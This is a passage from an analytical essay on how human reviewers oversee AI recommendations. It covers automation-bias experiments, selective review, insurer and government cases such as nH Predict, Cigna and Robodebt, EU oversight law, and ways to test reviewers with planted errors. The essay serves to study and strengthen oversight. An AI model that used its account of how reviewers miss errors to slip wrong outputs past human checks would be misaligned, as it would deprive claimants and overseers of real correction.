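A real system probably couldn't match the 20-point gain. The helpful labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", were never misleading. A system that is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong in a fifth of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, and its label is misleading in each of them. The helpful and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gain. Every participant saw labels, so the experiment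 doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

Participants rated the AI's help as more useful when it was confident (an average of 2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it wasn't (1.87). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designs its software to please users may therefore be tempted to make it sound confident.

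### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people think about a case before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and doctors have used some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. FARMSCAPE's "what if" sessions had a similar effect, though the farmers had chosen the questions and wanted to work through them.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well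 people chose the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so they lost most of the gain from rejecting wrong advice by also rejecting right advice.

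This trade-off would be much worse if the AI were more accurate. In 100 questions like these, where the AI is wrong on 25, forcing adds nearly five correct decisions when the AI is wrong and loses nearly four when it is right. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time and people reacted the same way, forcing would add about 0.4 correct decisions per 100 and lose about five. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did about 13 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The estimated loss is rough because it comes from small differences between averages, and people might react differently to a better system.

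Later experiments in which everyone answered first also had mixed results. The kidney specialists in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues seldom gave up a correct diagnosis but often kept a wrong one. In the experiments with logic puzzles and car prices, people often gave up correct answers. Participants in the car experiment averaged one harmful switch and 0.6 helpful switches in 12 decisions. Doctors who know their field may hold on to a first answer more firmly than people guessing at car prices.

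Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three forcing designs, but the designs would take up very different amounts of an office's time. Officials who must decide first do most of the work without the software. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to 1,000 cases, although an official could spend the time reading the file. Having to press a button to see the recommendation adds almost no time, but an official who never presses it gets no advice, just as a farmer gets none from an unopened forecast.

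People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that picks the design its reviewers prefer may therefore pick one that makes them miss more errors.

The researchers also worried that forcing would mostly help people who enjoy thinking hard, and the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing the ingredient to remove.

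### Warnings and training

A warning is much less burdensome than a forced delay. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people with no medical training diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of cell samples showed more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same nearly even mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

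In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some neither. The other two experiments recruited people online and tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong:

| Experiment and message | With AI advice | After the AI was switched off |
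|---|---|---|
| 1: No message about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: General warning, never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment, but in the third it had almost no effect while people had the AI's advice. After the AI was turned off, people who hadn't read the warning did clearly worse than people who had never had advice, but those who had read it did not. The warning may therefore have stopped some people from learning the AI's mistake. However, the difference between those who had read the warning and those who hadn't was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

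The first experiment also gives only weak support for Vicente and Matute's recommendation to tell people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. Stating the error rate reduced mistakes compared with saying nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The difference in mistakes between saying "20% wrong" and saying "80% correct" could easily be due to chance.

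In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants with AI advice said they had noticed it make mistakes, and those who had not read the warning estimated its error rate at 19.3% on average, close to the true 16.7%. They still followed the AI on about a third of the samples where it was always wrong. They resemble the grower who knows the forecast's average accuracy but trusts it equally near the weather station and in the sheltered valley. A warning that described the difficult samples might have worked better, but the experiments didn't test one. A benefits office would probably find "the software often misreads payslips from people with two jobs" more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

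Training could teach reviewers to recognise such cases, but general instruction in judging AI output isn't enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed flawed advice after AI training, although they might have done even worse without it. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that prompting doctors as they make a decision improves diagnosis more than teaching them about bias in advance. Reviewers may learn more from feedback on real or planted errors, because it would show them which mistakes they had missed.

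None of the experiments on warnings, mazes, meals, puzzles, reviews or car prices tested professionals. An experienced official may have information about a claim that the software lacks, and so might benefit more from a reason to stop and think. But they may also have approved thousands of correct recommendations and be harder to slow down than someone doing a 15-minute task online.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

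An organisation could also give reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an official has 1,000 minutes to review them. Assume for simplicity that the official never rejects a correct recommendation. The official could skim every case for a minute and catch 20% of the errors, or spend ten minutes on each of the 100 cases the system is least confident about and catch 80% of the errors among them.

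| Policy | Errors among the cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Review 100 uncertain cases, if confidence is informative | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| Review 100 uncertain cases, if confidence is uninformative | 5 | 4 | 46 |

Careful review catches 80% of the errors in the 100 cases, while skimming catches 20% of all the errors, so careful review catches more if those 100 cases contain more than a quarter of all the errors. If the confidence scores don't help predict errors, the 100 cases contain only a tenth of them, as a random selection would. If all the errors are in cases with high confidence scores, the official will catch none of them by reviewing the uncertain cases, however carefully.

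When the scores are informative, selective review also makes the official less likely to get used to finding no errors, because nearly a third of the cases they review are wrong, instead of one in 20.

Data from Bansal and colleagues suggest that an AI's confidence can help people find its errors. Their AI made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, and seven were among the 25 reviews about which it was less confident. Someone who read only those 25 could have caught seven of the eight errors. The same was true of the book reviews. This is encouraging, but the researchers had corrected the confidence scores and left out ambiguous reviews, and they didn't test a policy of sending only the uncertain cases to people.

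Bansal and colleagues tested a related approach, in which the AI gave arguments for both answers when it was unsure and only for its own answer when it was confident. People agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, as intended, but the accuracy of the person and AI together didn't clearly improve. The researchers suggest that people who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer themselves. Cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for the official, so sending them to a person helps only if that person has the time and evidence to decide them.

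Vardi and Sedoc point out that language models are often overconfident and can reverse a recommendation they gave with high confidence when asked the same question again. Their tests, which repeat or reword the question, could therefore identify some doubtful cases that a confidence score would miss. People judging the question independently also tended to agree more with recommendations that changed less in these tests, even after allowing for the model's stated confidence. But the tests would not catch a consistent error, such as a system misreading a payslip the same way every time.

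The only way to find out how many confident recommendations are wrong is to examine some of them. In the example, 20 of the 900 unreviewed recommendations are wrong if confidence is informative, and 45 if it isn't. A careful review of 100 of them, chosen at random, would find about two errors in the first case and four in the second. The official would need several such samples to tell whether confidence is informative, and each would take as long as reviewing the 100 uncertain cases.

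### Do people and AI do better together?

Even a good review process should be compared with letting the AI or the person decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vicente and Matute note that explanations made no significant difference in the same analysis.

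AI advice can still improve people's decisions. In the meal experiment, people chose the right ingredient 42% of the time alone and 56% of the time with advice. They would have done even better by following all of the advice, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

To improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are, a reviewer must be quite good at telling when it is wrong. Suppose an official would be right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the AI is right in 27 of those. To raise accuracy above 90%, the official must be almost four times as likely to override the AI in the disagreements where it is wrong as in those where it is right. When the official is more accurate than the AI, following their own judgement in doubtful cases reduces accuracy much less.

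*AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer meta-analysis, which AI agents keep up to date by finding new experiments, extracting the results and adding them to the total. In experiments that also tested AI alone, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This gap is larger than the earlier estimate, which may reflect better AI, since a stronger system is harder to improve on. But the two intervals overlap so much that the true gap may not have grown at all.

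These averages include many tasks where a person had little to add. MIT Sloan lists creating content among the kinds of work where combining people and AI is most likely to succeed, but a benefits official mostly accepts or rejects an answer. Bansal and colleagues tested three tasks on which people and the AI had similar accuracy, and found that people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three. The benefit was largest on the logic questions and smallest on the book reviews, where the AI was seldom right about the ones people found hard.

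Combining human and AI judgments can also improve accuracy without either reviewing the other's work. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Pooling the diagnoses of people and AI systems gave more accurate results than either group achieved alone, because the two made different mistakes. The people evidently knew things that the AI didn't, and pooling used that knowledge without anyone having to spot the AI's errors. But pooling needs a separate human diagnosis for every case. A benefits office that worked this way would still have to pay officials to decide each claim without seeing the software's answer, so the software would save little work.

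## Authority, time and accountability: what an organisation must give its reviewers

An official with clearly displayed information and plenty of evidence may recognise that a recommendation is wrong and still approve it, because overriding the software causes trouble with a manager. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a person appears to be in control but can't exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need.

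Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by asking when a person can reduce a risk. The person needs an action that would reduce it, enough knowledge to see when to act, enough control over their own attention and behaviour to follow through, and the wish to act. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. It seems to follow that an organisation can't fairly blame officials for missing errors it gave them no time to find.

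If one condition is missing, the others can have little effect. Suppose an official has time to read half the files properly, recognises 80% of the errors in them, dares to object to half of those, and has a supervisor who upholds half the objections. The office then corrects 10% of the errors. A better screen that raised recognition to 90% would increase this to about 11%, while making the official feel safe enough to object to every recognised error would increase it to 20%.

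### Power to say no

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, manages care for older patients who go from hospital to a nursing home. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with 6 million earlier ones and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. On paper, two people then review each case. A case manager recommends whether to keep paying, and a company doctor decides.

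Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that case managers had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Former employees said that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired. One said the company had fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

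Suppose a case manager has 27 patients and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each. The total is 459 days, so a 1% target allows fewer than five extra days for the whole group. A nursing home association described to the US Senate a patient whose discharge the algorithm predicted after about 13 days, but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. One such patient would exceed the whole group's allowance more than three times over unless others went home early.

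A case manager could also miss the target through bad luck. If the predictions are right on average, but actual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, someone with 500 such patients a year would miss the target in about one year out of three.

UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or encouraging employees to do so. It says that medical directors make decisions under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and that the target is one of several performance measures. Nursing homes also have a financial reason to keep patients too long, and several former employees found the algorithm helpful. But if people can lose their jobs for disagreeing with a prediction, their agreement is poor evidence that the prediction was right.

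The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from its nH Predict algorithm. A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, according to a news report submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The rise coincided with the company's use of nH Predict, but this doesn't prove that the algorithm caused it or that the extra denials were wrong.

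Even case managers who objected could fail to change the outcome. Employees complained in 2021 that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to Ross and Herman. The company says it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

### Time for each case

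At Cigna, another American insurer, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

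One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that takes about 40 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, so telling this doctor to be more careful would have achieved very little.

Cost explains why Cigna didn't hire more doctors. Former executives said that an ordinary medical denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If a proper review had cost $200, denying the claims would have lost money, so the saving depended on denying them without one.

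Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. A former executive who helped create it said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. ProPublica doesn't give an error rate. The rule may well have been right most of the time, but if so, the doctors' signatures added nothing to it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

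### Information the software did not have

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs.

The contractor was using the same video as the software, so the contractor's agreement only looked like independent confirmation. The software had also searched a large collection of photographs for a face that resembled the thief's, so it was likely to find someone a person would also mistake for the thief. In this position, even a careful and sincere reviewer's agreement can add almost no evidence.

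Reviewers do better when they know something the software doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about possible child neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Software gives them a risk score based on administrative records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that a technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information from the call, which the score did not use. We can't tell from this how often their final decisions were right, but it is good evidence from real work that reviewers can notice mistakes nobody has warned them about.

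Reviewers also need to be able to ask questions. One lawyer interviewed by Yu and Talwalkar said that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer about why a person seems likely to reoffend, but can't do that with an algorithmic risk score.

### Skill, and how people lose it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three things human oversight might achieve. People may take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. All three require skill, but taking over is especially demanding because the person has to do the whole task, perhaps after months of watching the system do it.

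In 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French accident investigators found, among other causes, that the pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy tested whether doctors can lose a skill within months of getting AI help. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked at how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

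| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the software became less attentive without it. This is worrying because an office or hospital may rely on the same people to notice when its software is wrong.

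However, the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose by about three quarters after the software arrived, so doctors may have been more rushed. In the last row, doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Lost skill alone can't easily explain that drop, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss is.

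A benefits office could help officials keep their skills by having them decide one claim in 20 without seeing the software's answer, though nobody has shown that one in 20 is enough. The office would also learn how often officials and the software disagree.

### Answering for the outcome

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when the people who run a system don't bear the consequences of its errors. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records. It spread each person's yearly earnings evenly across every fortnight, so someone with irregular work could appear to have claimed too much. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, but the scheme largely left recipients to disprove the debt. The government unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission reported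 in 2023 that lawyers had told officials in 2014 that this averaging would be unlawful without new legislation.

Splitting a review between people can also leave no one responsible for the decision. The case manager whom naviHealth fired used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger and that a company doctor made the final decision. If the doctor relied on her and the algorithm, nobody had really taken responsibility for it.

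Making reviewers answerable helps only if they answer for both kinds of mistake. Suppose an official gets five times as much blame for overriding a right recommendation as for approving a wrong one. If p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, overriding carries less expected blame only when

p > 5(1 − p)

or when p is above 83%. The official who found a contradictory payslip in the earlier example, and so put the probability at 68%, would be safer approving a recommendation that was probably wrong. Blame for missed errors alone would have the opposite effect and encourage needless overrides, much as Californian farms' staff advisers may recommend extra sprays because they fear an outbreak.

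### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias".

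Telling reviewers that AI makes mistakes is a weak remedy for automation bias. In the experiments on warnings, a general reminder worked well once and hardly at all the next time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can't do much about a manager who allows reviewers ten seconds per case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time or protection from penalties, although a court might decide that "authority" and "support" include them.

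These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
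| Systems for public authorities already in use on those dates | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that installs a system in 2027, before the December deadline, could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The same regulation weakened a general duty on AI training. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

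For facial recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify each match separately, though laws can exempt the police where this would be disproportionate. The second check helps less if both people look at the same blurred picture, because they may make the same mistakes. If each person misses 30% of false matches, 9% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% do when their mistakes are the same.

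Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation might try to escape this rule by paying someone to click "approve". To address this, European regulators said in 2018 guidance that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. They also said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office added in 2020 that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely.

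The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An agency therefore can't avoid the rule just because the lender makes the final decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since allowed most solely automated decisions, which it defines as those with no meaningful human involvement. It sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change gives organisations less reason to hire token reviewers. They must tell people about a decision and let them contest it and ask for human intervention, but these rights protect people only if they complain, and Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal.

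### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Reviewers often fail to recognise wrong advice and override good advice. Requiring human review can therefore make things worse, because it lets governments adopt flawed software on the promise of a check that doesn't work. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the reviewer. Green gives the example of Detroit, where the authorities blamed the people who used the facial recognition software.

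There is some evidence that having a human involved reassures people whether or not it helps. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved. Patients may assume that a doctor can explain or change an AI's diagnosis even if the doctor can do neither. Policymakers also seem to find human oversight reassuring. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

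One reply is that people can catch errors, as they did in Allegheny County. A case from Michigan supports this only in part. The state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. Robert Charette's 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum* reports that about 85% of some 40,000 accusations made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of some 22,600 in which a person played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so we can't credit the whole gap to the reviewers. If the reviewers did help, about 10,000 of the accusations in their group were still wrong.

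Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, and work out what makes oversight effective. On their account, a reviewer with no time or authority fails for reasons that an organisation can fix. They also mention systems that propose a set of answers very likely to contain the right one, and ask a person to choose only when the set has more than one. This made people more accurate on some tasks. In-Mind adds that oversight can serve purposes besides catching errors, such as giving people someone to explain their circumstances to. This helps only if the person listening can change the decision.

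The disagreement is partly about staff time. Agencies often buy software to save it, and a reviewer with enough time to examine each case may use up most of the saving. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025). He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. This seems right for decisions such as fraud accusations, where mistakes can ruin lives, but it would be excessive for software that sorts an office's post.

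### Measuring whether review works

An organisation that wants such evidence could plant known errors among real cases. Airports do this when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked the same way. Undercover tests can reveal failures that leave no other trace. In 2015, ABC News reported that American investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

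A benefits office could plant 50 recommendations based on misread payslips. If officials caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%. The office should also plant unusual recommendations that are correct, or an official could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looks odd. And it would have to remove the planted refusals before anyone sent them to a claimant.

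Planted errors also make it easier to reward checking. In the earlier example, where 2% of recommendations were wrong, an official needed a bonus of $714 for each error found. If planted errors raised the rate to 10%, $143 would be enough. The total cost would not fall, because the bonuses would still have to cover the effort of every check, but officials would earn them more regularly.

This method tests officials only on errors that someone has thought of. If the office plants misread payslips but the software's real problem is out-of-date rules on housing costs, officials may pass the test and miss most of the actual mistakes. They may also learn to recognise the planted cases.

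Audits of real decisions can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. The office takes a random sample of approved and rejected recommendations and has experienced staff decide those cases again. The staff don't see the software's answer or the first official's decision, because either may anchor their judgment. Even a blind audit will miss mistakes that the auditors share, such as a misunderstanding of the rules, and it can't settle cases where the right answer never becomes known.

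Using appeals as a substitute requires no extra data collection, but it can make the error rate look too low or too high. If 5% of people appeal and every appeal succeeds, the insurer sees errors in only 5% of its denials, even if all its denials were wrong. Ross and Herman report that insurers or an independent body eventually reverse most denials of skilled nursing care. If that covers only denials that patients appealed, it may overstate the error rate across all denials, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

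With audited cases, the office can calculate separate override rates for right and wrong advice, the measure that distinguished Cole from Brook. It needs many audited cases, because if 2% of recommendations are wrong, it must audit about 2,500 to find 50 wrong ones. The two rates also count a wrongly refused $20 payment and a wrongly refused year's income equally, unless the office weights mistakes by the harm done. They may also include objections that a supervisor later reversed, so at a company like naviHealth they could make review look much more effective than it was.

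### How far the farm comparison holds

A farmer who ignores a forecast bears most of the loss if that is a mistake, so the decision is some evidence of what the forecast was worth. An official's decision not to check a recommendation is much weaker evidence of what the check was worth, because the loss falls on the claimant. The organisation can still calculate the value of a check in the same way, but it has to include the claimant's loss.

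The farmer's freedom to ignore the tool matters just as much. Developers of farm software could see that people had stopped using it, and some tried to find out why. An official who loses interest can keep approving recommendations, and the records won't show the change. An office could track unchecked approvals by adding an "approved without checking" button, but officials would use it honestly only if it carried no penalty, and some managers wouldn't like the numbers. The professionals whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed were more like farmers, because they could choose whether to consult AI, and they weighed their own liability and workload in deciding.

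Local knowledge was the best reason for a farmer to override a program, and it is an equally good reason for staff who have listened to a caller or met a patient. A reviewer who sees only the file that the software has already read has no such knowledge. Giving that reviewer more authority will do little good unless they can also telephone the claimant or ask for another document.

One advantage of officials seeing more cases than farmers is that they can learn quickly how reliable the software is, if they find out what happened in those cases. Farmers learned slowly because they had to wait for crops to grow. Officials often learn slowly because nobody tells them the outcomes, which their employer can change.

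Mistakes also spread further when software handles many cases. If it misreads a common type of payslip, it can harm thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern, whereas one farmer's bad decision affects one farm. Once an official has found the cause, correcting these cases one at a time is a poor use of their time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review results across many cases and change or retrain the system. SIRATAC's operators did something similar when they updated its estimates of insecticide performance each season.

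The comparison with farm software is weakest where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. Scientists who built that software often underestimated what farmers already knew, so it made sense for farmers to make the final decision. In-Mind asks how often doctors who diagnose 80% of patients correctly could spot the errors of a hypothetical AI that gets 90% right. If they can't, asking them to approve every diagnosis does little to protect patients, even if they have plenty of time and full authority. They could do more good by seeing patients whose circumstances the AI has no information about, auditing a random sample of its diagnoses, and helping to decide whether the hospital should use it.
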